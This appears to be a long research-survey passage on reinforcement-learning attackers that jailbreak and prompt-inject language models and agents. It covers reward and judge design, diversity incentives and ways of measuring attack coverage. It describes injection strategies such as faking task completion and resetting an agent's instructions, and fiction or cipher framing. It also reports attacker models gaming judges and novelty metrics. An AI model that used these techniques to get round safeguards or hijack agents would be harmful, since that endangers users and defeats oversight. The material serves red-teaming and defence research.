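GPT-Red's jailbreak training uses rubrics that score how close the target's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, because no single action shows that a jailbreak succeeded. The attacker gets partial reward when the target partly complies, so it can learn before any attack fully succeeds.

If a rubric scores only the reply, the attacker can earn a high score by writing the harmful content itself and asking the target to translate it, even though the reply gives the user no new information. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks of this kind, as well as attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations.

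The rule against translation removes false alarms, but the plausibility rule probably removes real attacks too. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu, Wang and colleagues collected hide the request in a cipher, which few ordinary users would do. If the filter rejects ciphers, GPT-Red can't learn to use them, however well they work. The plausibility rule may still be reasonable for a developer who mainly wants to protect against realistic misuse. Wallace and colleagues don't report what happens without either rule.

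Even with these filters, some replies are hard to score. In the paper's example, the attacker's goal is a procedure for making a nerve agent, and its prompt asks how to make an invented perfume ingredient with the same name. OpenAI withheld the reply because it contained harmful text, so readers can't check how much of it would help someone make the real substance and how much was generic chemistry.

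### Comparing each attack with the best so far

AutoInject's comparison reward doesn't require any attack to succeed. GPT-4o mini reads the attacker's goal, the user's task and both suffixes, reasons about which is more likely to work, and then answers 1 for the new one or 0 for the old one. Chen and colleagues use the probability of the answer 1, relative to the two answers together, as a comparison score *c*. The full reward is

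*R* = 0.7*s* + 0.3*u* + γ*c*,

where *s* is 1 if the target carries out the attacker's task and *u* is 1 if it completes the user's task. The weight γ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after 10% of the query budget, to 0.3 after 30% and to 0.1 after half.

At the start, when γ is 0.8, GPT-4o mini's guess can outweigh an actual success. A suffix that fails but leaves the user's task intact, with *c* = 0.9, scores 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.02. One that succeeds but disrupts the user's task, with *c* = 0.3, scores 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94. Once γ drops to 0.5, the failed suffix scores 0.75 and the successful one scores 0.85.

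Chen and colleagues tested the contributions of training and the comparison score on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Version | Success against GPT-4.1 nano | Success against GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the comparison score | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training without it | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No training, with the comparison score | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against GPT-5 nano, the comparison score adds about 12 percentage points when the attacker is learning but only 2 when it isn't. It therefore helps mainly by providing a training signal when successes are rare, as Chen and colleagues intended. It makes little difference against the easier target.

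The ablation measures success rates, so it doesn't show whether the comparison score changes the kinds of attack found, though it might well do so. GPT-4o mini rates each suffix by how promising it looks, without seeing how the target responds. Chen and colleagues expect it to favour familiar techniques, such as plausibly imitating system instructions. An unfamiliar attack would get less reward until it worked. The score doesn't rule out such attacks, since AutoInject also produced its strings of disconnected liturgical words.

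### How a small reward can take over

When RL-Hammer's attacker got even a small separate reward for correct format, it learned the format and little else, probably because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all eight attacks in a group fail, four of them have the right format, and the format bonus is 0.01. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.005, so the correctly formatted attacks get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as if the bonus were 1.

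Against a robust target, nearly every group of attacks fails at first, so if format were rewarded on its own, the attacker could learn only format from most groups. RL-Hammer avoids this by rewarding format only when the attack also succeeds.

The same rescaling applies to a classifier's mistakes. If every attack in a group fails but the classifier gives them slightly different scores, GRPO turns those small differences into full-sized updates. This helps when the higher-scoring failures came closer to working, as AutoInject's comparison is meant to ensure. When the differences come from noise or bias in the classifier, the attacker learns from those errors instead.

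### Judges and unfamiliar replies

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of replies, but attacks can change the style of the replies it has to score. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how much style alone matters. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, a news report or a story. A human annotator confirmed that the rewriting had almost never changed whether a reply was harmful. Lists and news reports mostly had small effects on the four judges they tested, but stories had larger ones:

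| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier's increase of 24 percentage points is only 12 replies in a small sample, but a difference of this size could have a large effect on a trained attacker. Suppose two strategies always succeed, but one makes the target answer as a story and the other gets a plain answer. The HarmBench classifier would reward the first 64% of the time and the second 88%. At β = 0.1, the optimal attacker's ratio of story to plain-answer strategies would be one-eleventh of the reference model's. Fiction is a standard framing for jailbreaks, so a judge with this weakness could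 hide a kind of attack that testers already know about.

The HarmBench classifier was also the judge for RL-Hammer's jailbreaks, so their near-perfect success rates are less certain than its prompt-injection results.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies to real attacks. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Mila and other institutions ran five attack methods against four open models, used one judge to select the replies that looked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. On these replies, four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than a coin flip on average.

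The replies were unusually difficult to judge because the selection left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so the results don't show that the judges are nearly useless in general. The selection also makes the study much more informative about false alarms than about missed failures. But replies that one judge has already flagged are a good model of what a trained attacker produces, since the attacker searches for such replies. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions wouldn't work. With a stricter standard, they would have found more false alarms.

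A judge's false alarms add up over many attempts. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, that many attempts would produce about ten apparent successes against a target that never fails. The study found that judge errors inflated the success rate of Best-of-N in particular. None of the five methods used an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer does, and it makes nearly ten times as many attempts during training. Its attacker would also learn to repeat whatever the judge had wrongly rewarded.

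The study recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and people confirm half of the flagged replies, the corrected rate is 40%. This makes the score more accurate, but it doesn't count harmful replies that the judge missed or make up for the attacker's training on false alarms.

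The researchers also released ReliableBench, a set of harmful requests on which judges are more consistent. Training an attacker on such requests should give it a less noisy reward. But it would also steer the attacker away from harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda, where a developer may know least about how the target behaves.

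## Which other training choices widen the search?

Once an attacker has one attack that works reliably, neither an ordinary success reward nor the KL penalty pushes it to find another. Researchers have therefore changed other parts of the training, including the reward, the target, the goals and the starting model. Most of these changes make the attacks more varied, but usually in topic or wording. There is much less evidence that the attacks work in new ways.

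### Rewards for randomness and novelty

Curiosity-driven red-teaming, the method of Hong and colleagues, adds two kinds of term to the usual objective. The attacker maximises

E[*R*(*y*) − β *D*(π ‖ π₀) − λₑ log π(*a*) + Σᵢ λᵢ *B*ᵢ(*a*)],

where *a* is the attack, *y* is the target's response and the λs are weights. The third term is an entropy bonus, since the average of −log π(*a*) is the attacker's entropy. Each *B*ᵢ is a novelty reward that compares the attack with every attack written so far in training. One of them penalises shared word sequences of several lengths *n*:

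*B*₁(*a*) = −Σₙ SelfBLEU(*a*, *n*).

The other penalises similar meaning, using the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings φ and summing over all earlier attacks *a*′:

*B*₂(*a*) = −Σ cos(φ(*a*), φ(*a*′)).

Novelty rewards depend on which attacks the model has already tried, but an entropy bonus doesn't. Suppose an attacker knows ten attacks that work and picks among them uniformly at random. Its entropy is log 10 on the first day of training and still log 10 after a million repeats, so the entropy bonus never falls. The novelty rewards fall with each repeat, which gives the attacker a reason to look for an eleventh attack.

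Hong and colleagues tested each part of their method on the film-review task. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 made the attacks more varied, but much less than the full method did. The entropy bonus alone made attacks slightly more varied in meaning but not in wording. The word-sequence reward increased both kinds of variety, and all three terms together gave the most variety at about the same success rate. When the attacker wrote instructions for two small chatbots, the full method also found more successful attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding variety in the target's responses worked less well, because an attacker can get new responses with attacks it has already tried.

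In their most striking but least convincing result, the 137-million-parameter attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. One published prompt asks about playing college football, and the reply politely denies that college football is a real activity. Another reply explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives it a 94% probability of being toxic. These replies are strange but hardly toxic. A novelty reward widens the search for anything the classifier scores highly, including harmless replies it misclassifies.

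The attacker can also exploit the novelty measure. When Wen and colleagues gave RL-Hammer similar rewards, it raised its novelty scores by changing capitalization or by placing an unrelated question before the same injection.

PISmith uses an entropy bonus without a novelty reward. Yin, Geng and colleagues found that plain GRPO, when successes were rare, reinforced the particular wording of the few attacks that had happened to work. The attacks then became more alike, which made further successes less likely. PISmith counters this with the bonus *b*(*m*) × *H*(π), which it adds only while the entropy *H*(π) is below a cap, for example 0.5, so that the attacks stay coherent. The weight *b*(*m*) depends on the average reward *m* in the current step:

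*b*(*m*) = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)(τ − *m*)/τ if *m* < τ, and *b*₀ otherwise.

The weight starts near its maximum *b*₁ when almost every attack fails and falls to *b*₀ once the average reward reaches the threshold τ.

The cap allows many wordings but doesn't require more than one strategy. If the cap of 0.5 is entropy per token in natural-log units, as is usual, it equals an even choice between about 1.6 tokens at each position. A 50-token injection could then have about e²⁵, or 70 billion, typical wordings that all present the injected task in the same way. PISmith's ablation shows that the bonus greatly increases success, but it didn't measure how many strategies the attacker used.

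### Success as a requirement

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that testers shouldn't maximise the success score at all. A reply that a classifier rates 96% likely to be unsafe is hardly more useful to a tester than one it rates at 83%, yet an ordinary reward pushes the attacker towards the higher score. DiveR-CT instead requires the average score to reach a threshold *d* and spends the rest of the training pressure on variety:

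maximise E[*V*(*a*)] subject to E[*R*(*y*)] ≥ *d*.

Here *V* contains the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. A second constraint keeps the attacks fluent. To enforce the success requirement, training adds λ(E[*R*(*y*)] − *d*) to the objective, raising λ while the attacker is below the threshold *d* and lowering it once the attacker exceeds *d*.

DiveR-CT also changes how new attacks are compared with past ones. Hong and colleagues average a new attack's similarity over the whole history, so each past attack matters less as the history grows. Suppose the history contains 10,000 attacks, and a new attack has a similarity of 0.1 with each. Repeating the new attack 16 times raises its average similarity only from 0.1 to 0.101, so the attacker can keep repeating it with almost no loss of novelty. DiveR-CT compares each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours, so after 16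 repeats the average similarity is 1 and the attack no longer counts as novel.

Zhao and colleagues attacked a small GPT-2 chatbot and adjusted the curiosity method's settings so that both methods had similar success rates. In the table, higher numbers mean more variety. The Vendi score, which is scaled here, estimates the effective number of different items in a set.

| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score for meaning |
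|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, *d* = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, *d* = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, least weight on success | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, *d* = 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

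Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from using some kind of novelty reward. DiveR-CT's further gain in average distance is small compared with the variation between runs, but its Vendi scores are clearly higher. Adding the nearest-neighbour reward to the curiosity method raised its Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102, closing a little under half of the gap to DiveR-CT, at a broadly similar success rate.

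The choice of classifier also affected which attacks DiveR-CT found. After Zhao and colleagues replaced the original classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT produced attacks about cybersecurity. It had found none with the original classifier, and the other methods found none with either. In the terms used earlier, cybersecurity is a new goal. The team also noticed frequent requests for satire, jokes and exaggeration, which are closer to a way of attacking but are familiar to human testers.

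A success requirement helps when the target is robust. The curiosity method uses fixed weights, so if successes are rare, the attacker can earn most of its reward from novel failures. When Zhao and colleagues switched the target from the GPT-2 chatbot to Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply. DiveR-CT automatically raises the weight on success when successes are rare, and its success rate held up much better. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right novelty weight may depend on the model and the task.

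### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied them to attackers. Their reward for an attack is

*R*(*a*) = exp(E[log *s*(*y*)]/β) × π₀(*a*)^(1/γ),

where *s*(*y*) is the classifier's probability that the response is toxic, and β and γ control the weight given to toxicity and to fluency. The training loss is

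*L*(*a*) = (log *Z* + log π(*a*) − log *R*(*a*))²,

where *Z* is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. The loss is zero for every attack only when π(*a*) = *R*(*a*)/*Z*.

The GFlowNet loss keeps the attacker from settling on a single attack. Suppose only two attacks work and each has a reward of 1, so *Z* = 2 and each should have a probability of 50%. An attacker that writes the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time already earns the maximum average reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't push it to write the second more often. The GFlowNet loss does, because it is about 0.47 for the first attack and 15.3 for the second.

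This correction works only if the neglected attack appears in training. Lee and colleagues store earlier attacks in a replay buffer and draw about half of their training samples from it. The current attacker model generates the rest, often at a randomly chosen temperature. Standard policy-gradient methods train mainly on fresh samples, so an attack that the model has stopped writing no longer affects the updates.

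With γ = 1, the GFlowNet's target distribution has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, so it also keeps the reference model's odds between equally effective texts. Setting γ to 2 would reduce 10,000-to-1 odds to 100-to-1. A GFlowNet's main advantage is that its training is less likely to lose patterns before it reaches the optimum, but it can't recover a strategy that the attacker never samples.

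On targets with safety training, the GFlowNet attacker remained varied but often failed. Lee and colleagues added a second stage in which they returned to the original attacker and fine-tuned it on the successful attacks stored during the first stage, giving each one equal weight. They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, and tried 1,024 prompts from each on ten other models:

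| Training method | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on the ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human-written prompts | 4% | 0–6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98% | 91% on one, 0% on nine |
| Curiosity | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet and second stage | 85% | 23–77% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning had settled on nearly identical prompts, so they worked either almost always or not at all. The second stage took about two hours, compared with 42 for the first, but it depends on the first stage for its dataset. An attempt to build the same dataset with the curiosity method against Llama-2-7b-chat produced no successful attacks, compared with 9,021 from the GFlowNet.

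A larger attacker succeeded more often, but its attacks were barely more varied. Replacing the small GPT-2 attacker with a one-billion-parameter Llama raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 81% to 93%, while the average distance between attacks went from 0.829 to 0.833.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, traced much of the GFlowNet's remaining narrowness to *Z*. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, and a bad estimate of the sum gives misleading updates. Their method compares two attacks at a time, which makes *Z* cancel:

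*L*(*a*, *a*′) = (log[π(*a*)/π(*a*′)] − log[*R*(*a*)/*R*(*a*′)])².

They prove that this loss has the same optimum as the original. They also ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since noise in the classifier could explain the difference. They replace the reference-model factor in the reward with a fluency filter, which rejects an attack if its least likely tokens are too improbable.

The team then counted the distinct successful attacks among 1,024 from each method, grouping attacks with similar embeddings. The target was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also tested *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), a larger attacker trained with GRPO against several other models, without retraining it for this target.

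| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Curiosity | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The ablations suggest that the fluency filter mattered more than removing *Z*. With the original loss, replacing the reference-model factor with the filter increased the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Changing to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108. The first increase supports the argument that the pull towards the reference model narrows the search. Without the factor or the filter, the attacker found no successful attacks with either loss, because it drifted into gibberish that the classifier gave moderate scores.

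These counts are of prompts with different meanings, but the prompts may differ mostly in what they ask for. The examples that Lee and colleagues publish are direct requests for help with crimes such as fraud and theft. An attacker could get a high count by asking about a hundred crimes in the same plain way, even though it uses only one prompt construction.

### A target that changes

A developer who can retrain the target has another option, which is to fix each weakness as the attacker finds it. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, repeat the following cycle:

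1. Train the attacker for a set number of steps and save every attack that scores above a threshold.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse the saved attacks.
3. Reset the attacker to the reference model, empty its replay buffer and start again.

Attacks from earlier cycles no longer earn much reward, so the attacker has to find others. Resetting the attacker removes what it learned against the previous version of the target. The saved attacks stay in a common dataset, which the team uses at the end to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original target.

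Yun and colleagues added this cycle to GFlowNet training and compared it with an ordinary GFlowNet. They trained one defender on each method's attacks, then tested it against the other method's attacks. The new attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on GFlowNet attacks, while the GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the defender trained on the new ones. The paper describes this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the two rates come from different defenders, so the result is better evidence that the new attacks cover most of the GFlowNet attacks. The cycle increased computation by only 6%.

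The defenders trained on the new attacks also resisted a wider range of methods. On average across four small target models, they blocked 99.7% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for defenders trained on GFlowNet attacks and 82.9% for those trained on curiosity attacks.

In the published examples, the ordinary GFlowNet repeatedly generates questions about how to find where someone lives. With the changing target, the attacker also generates questions about violence and racial hatred. Both sets consist of short, direct questions, so here too the added variety is mainly in subject matter.

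Changing the target could also hide some weaknesses. Safety training on one attack often makes a model refuse related requests, including ones the attacker hasn't tried. Those requests might still work on the original model, but the attacker would no longer be rewarded for finding them. The final fine-tuning may fix these weaknesses, which is good for defence, but they would still be missing from the list of known weaknesses.

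### Varied goals and a record of earlier attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) separated variety of goals from variety of method. They first had a language model produce thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. For example, if the goal is to make the target encourage daily exercise, the question is whether the reply does so. The attacker's reward is the probability that a judge model answers yes. This let them train one attacker on many different prompt injections, for which no general classifier exists.

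Different goals didn't stop the attacker from reusing a method. In one example, it asked for a satirical opinion piece whether the subject was running over protesters or robbing people. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker make five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, it learned whether the attack had worked and received a request for a different one. From the second attempt on, the reward included

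*R*(different) = 1 − max cos(φₛ(*a*), φₛ(*a*′)),

where the maximum is over the earlier attempts *a*′ at the same goal. The embedding φₛ is meant to represent only the style of an attack. To calculate it, the team took the embeddings of all the plainly stated goals in a batch and removed from each attack's embedding the part that lies in the space they span. Changing the subject should then earn little, while changing the approach should earn more.

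The full reward multiplies the difference term by the success reward and a length penalty. On the first attempt, a term for similarity to a plain statement of the goal replaces the difference term. Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker can't earn a high reward by neglecting one aim to do well on the others. An attack with a success score of 0.9 and a difference score of 0.1 gets only 0.09 before the length penalty.

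The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. Success rates and variety scores are averages over ten attempts per goal and, for the trained attackers, over three training runs. In each pair of variety scores, the first is for the whole attack and the second is for its style.

| Method | Injection success | Injection variety | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak variety |
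|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no training | 2% | 0.23 / 0.78 | 1% | 0.24 / 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | – | – | 96% | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| Curiosity | – | – | 69% | 0.08 / 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single attempt | 32% | 0.21 / 0.56 | 89% | 0.11 / 0.31 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for any difference | 42% | 0.20 / 0.50 | 86% | 0.15 / 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for difference in style | 35% | 0.20 / 0.62 | 79% | 0.14 / 0.48 |

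The style reward made jailbreaks about 50% more varied in style than training on single attempts did, but it lowered their success rate by 10 percentage points. For prompt injections, the differences in style between the trained attackers were within the variation between runs. Runs varied even more for the curiosity method, whose jailbreak success rate averaged 69%, with a spread of 42 percentage points.

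In the five-attempt design, an attacker could learn five styles and use them in the same order for every goal, because the reward compares each attempt only with earlier attempts at the same goal. This doesn't seem to have happened. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks on different goals at the same step became more varied in later steps, whereas a fixed order of styles would have made them alike.

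The jailbreak attackers mostly produced attacks that didn't match their assigned goals. Their success reward was the average of the goal-specific score and the score from a general moderation classifier, so an attack that triggered the classifier but didn't match the goal could still earn half the maximum. On the goal-specific test, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. The prompt-injection attackers didn't have this problem because the goal-specific score was their only measure of success.

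Some of the other terms narrow the search. The similarity term rewards a first attempt that stays close to a plain statement of the goal, which would discourage a cipher or a long fictional frame. The length penalty also discourages elaborate attacks. Beutel and colleagues intended the similarity term to widen the search, because the plain statements vary with the goal and attacks that stay close to them should vary too. They penalised length because real people are more likely to discover short, simple attacks, and because the attacker could otherwise raise its variety score by adding irrelevant text.

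Varied training cases can also help an attacker that has no reward for variety. Yin, Geng and colleagues expanded PISmith's training set from 100 examples of one question-answering task to 300 examples of three tasks. Its average success per attempt on the 13 benchmarks rose from 87% to 99%. Two of the added tasks are also in the test, but they can account for at most 4 points of the 12-point gain. On AgentDojo, adding software tasks to the office tasks used in training raised success against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%. Both changes also added data, so the gains may not come entirely from variety.

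### Does warm-up data bring the templates back?

Developers can fine-tune an attacker on existing attacks before reinforcement learning begins. This makes early successes more likely, but the attacker also starts out favoring strategies in the data over equally effective ones that the data lacks. Describing a strategy in the attacker's prompt creates a similar bias.

Lee et al. and Kwon et al. warmed up their attackers on prompts from two public datasets of harmful requests. Zhao et al. object that this makes the search depend on attacks people already have, and their method, DiveR-CT, uses no such data. But the trained attackers did more than repeat their examples. Lee et al.'s attacker had a 4% success rate against Gemma-2b-it after fine-tuning on the 3,003 prompts alone, compared with 85% after the full training. Since AdvBench, one of the two datasets, consists of plain harmful requests,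 the warm-up probably leads attackers to reuse human topics more than human templates.

*Jailbreak-R1* is a more direct test because, according to Wen and colleagues, it uses a large curated warm-up dataset and several training stages. RL-Hammer uses no warm-up data. On AdvBench, RL-Hammer nearly always succeeded against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded 10% of the time against GPT-4o and 1% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rising to 47% and 3% with ten attempts.

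The attacker without warm-up was therefore much more effective but less varied. RL-Hammer tends to use one pattern for all its attacks, whereas nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's 75 successes in the test by Kwon and colleagues counted as distinct. This comparison can't isolate the effect of warm-up, because the two systems also differ in their training targets and methods. But it does show that warm-up on curated attacks needn't reduce an attacker to a few fixed texts.

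Leaving out warm-up data does not exclude human templates. RL-Hammer starts from a Llama model that has probably read many descriptions of jailbreaks, and its instructions suggest the prefix-and-suffix form that some of its attacks take. A cleaner experiment would remove every example of one known strategy, such as roleplay, from the warm-up data and the instructions, then check whether the trained attacker rediscovers it.

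### Several training runs

A tester can also widen the search by training several attackers, because RL-Hammer settles on different strategies with different random seeds. The number of runs needed depends on how often a run settles on each strategy, which Wen and colleagues don't report. If a strategy appears in one run in ten, the tester needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. RL-Hammer uses almost 100,000 attacks per run, so 22 runs would take about 2 million queries.

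Independent runs waste much of this effort rediscovering the common strategy. *Active Attacks* avoids some of this waste by training the target to refuse earlier attacks before the next run begins. A developer with access to the target's weights could do the same with RL-Hammer. An outside tester can't retrain the target, but could withhold the reward from any attack that uses a known strategy, if a judge can reliably recognise that strategy in new wording.

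## How is coverage measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Coverage is the number of strategies an attacker has made work against a target, divided by the number that would work if tried. Testers can count the first number once they agree on what counts as one strategy, but nobody knows the second. An attacker with 20 working strategies has found 80% of them if 25 exist and 1% if 2,000 exist, and its results look the same either way.

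The success rate doesn't measure coverage, because one can rise while the other falls. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a red-teaming system for AI agents and counts each combination of harmful consequence, injection method and injection source as one vulnerability. Damianakis and Psounis report in *AutoPI* (2026) that a version of the system that only refined promising attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. The same gap appears in tests of three defences, which removed between 7% and 19% of the vulnerabilities without reducing the number of injection methods that worked.

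Researchers therefore use measures they can calculate, such as how much the attacks differ from one another or how many categories on a fixed list they cover.

### Differences between texts

Self-BLEU, which Perez and colleagues used, measures word overlap by exact spelling. If the calculation is case-sensitive, "close the window" and "CLOSE THE WINDOW" have no words in common. Self-BLEU can also score different strategies as similar, because two attacks with the same goal often have to repeat the same names and account numbers.

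Embedding distance is 1 − cos(φ(*a*), φ(*a*′)). It handles paraphrases better than Self-BLEU, but the embedding vector φ(*a*) represents the whole text, including the goal and any padding. Suppose an attack consists of a fixed injection and an unrelated opening question, and its vector points in the direction *s* + *wq*. Here *s* is a vector of length 1 for the injection, *q* is one for the question, and *w* is the question's weight. If the questions are unrelated to the injection and to one another, the cosine between two such attacks is

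1/(1 + *w*²).

When there is no question, the distance between the attacks is 0. It rises to 0.5 when *w* is 1 and to 0.8 when *w* is 2, although the injection hasn't changed.

Testers can also ask a language model whether two attacks use the same strategy. This is the right question, but the answer depends on how the model distinguishes an attack's strategy from its wording and subject.

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker is trained to raise such scores. They trained versions of RL-Hammer with an extra reward for low similarity between attacks, using four measures: BLEU, embedding similarity, GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. In the table, lower numbers mean more variety.

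| Extra reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | Judged to use the same strategy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |
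| Bare goals, no attacker | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |

Every attacker improved the score it was rewarded for, and its attack success rate stayed at 97% or higher. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same strategy again and again. The attackers had raised the BLEU reward by varying capitals and wording, and the embedding reward by opening with irrelevant questions. The paper prints examples only for these two rewards, so readers can't check what the attackers did when trained on BERTScore or the judge's verdict.

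The measures also disagree. The BLEU reward slightly raised the attacks' embedding similarity, from 0.65 to 0.72. The judge also missed the trick with the irrelevant questions. It rated almost every pair from the embedding-trained attacker as using different strategies, even though nobody had trained that attacker to fool it. It gave the same verdict on the bare goals, which use no strategy, so it may have mistaken a change of subject for a change of strategy. Its instructions didn't define "strategy", so a clear definition might improve its ratings.

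Embedding distance can mislead even when the attacker isn't rewarded for it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker against a small Phi-4 model, which learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. At the final check, the average distance between eight attacks on the same harmful request was 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's average in three training runs. Meanwhile, the success rate of first attempts against the original Phi-4 model had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

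Some of this loss of variety comes from the attacks getting longer. They roughly doubled in length in two of the runs, and longer attacks were closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the three figures rose to 71%, 68% and 72%, so length may explain about a fifth of the apparent loss.

The distances also did not show how concentrated the strategies were. Tava sorted the successful training attacks into seven families, such as roleplay and instruction override. By the last update, 79% of the successes in one run used hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment. In another run, 32% did, and three other families had between 17% and 30% each. The two runs had kept nearly the same share of their original distance, 64% and 62%, so a tester who saw only the distances would have thought the two attackers equally narrow.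 The family labels are rough, because they come from the same embedding model as the distances.

### A dictionary of strategies

*PIPETTE* proposes a measure that is meant to ignore wording and subject. A small language model reads each successful injection and writes a record for every strategy it finds. Each record contains a name for the strategy, the passage that carries it, and an explanation of how that passage draws the agent away from the user's task. The explanation leaves out task details, so names and account numbers should not affect the comparison.

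An embedding model then turns each explanation into a vector of length 1. Thousands of these vectors describe the same few strategies in slightly different words, so the program looks for a small set of vectors that can rebuild all of them. If the columns of *X* are the explanations, it finds a dictionary *D* and a table of weights Γ that minimise

½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

Here ‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² is the error in rebuilding the explanations, and ‖Γ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Penalising that sum pushes most weights to zero, so each explanation becomes a mixture of a few dictionary entries. This suits attacks that combine several strategies in one text.

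The dictionary starts with 32 entries. A language model reads the records that contribute most to each entry and names it, and the program merges near-duplicates. One published entry covers injections that pretend the user's task is finished and then reset the agent's instructions. Another covers injections that present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's task list.

The Explainability Score estimates how well a dictionary accounts for a new injection. The program extracts the injection's strategies, expresses each one as a mixture of dictionary entries, and shows the five most relevant entries to a grader model, Qwen3-14B. The grader splits the new strategy into components, weights each critical component 2 and each minor one 1, and calculates the share of the total weight that the entries match. That share determines a rating from 1 to 5, which drops by a point, though never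 below 1, if any critical component is unmatched. The program rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them over the injection's strategies.

Suppose a strategy has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary matches one critical component and the minor one. The matched share by weight is 3/5, which earns a rating of 2, but the missing critical component lowers the rating to 1, so the score is 0. An average score of 0.20 could therefore mean that the dictionary fully explains one attack in five and scores zero on the rest, not that it covers 20% of each attack.

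The team used this score to check whether trained attackers keep finding new strategies. If they do, a dictionary built from their successful attacks should get better at explaining unseen attacks. The team built a new dictionary after every 25 training steps, using all the successful attacks so far. The unseen attacks came from ChatInject, a set of ready-made injections that imitate chat formatting.

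RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and near 0.35 against Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising, or fell, after the first two dictionaries. The team then trained its own attacker, with an extra reward for successful attacks that the current dictionary explained poorly. That attacker's scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77 against the same two targets.

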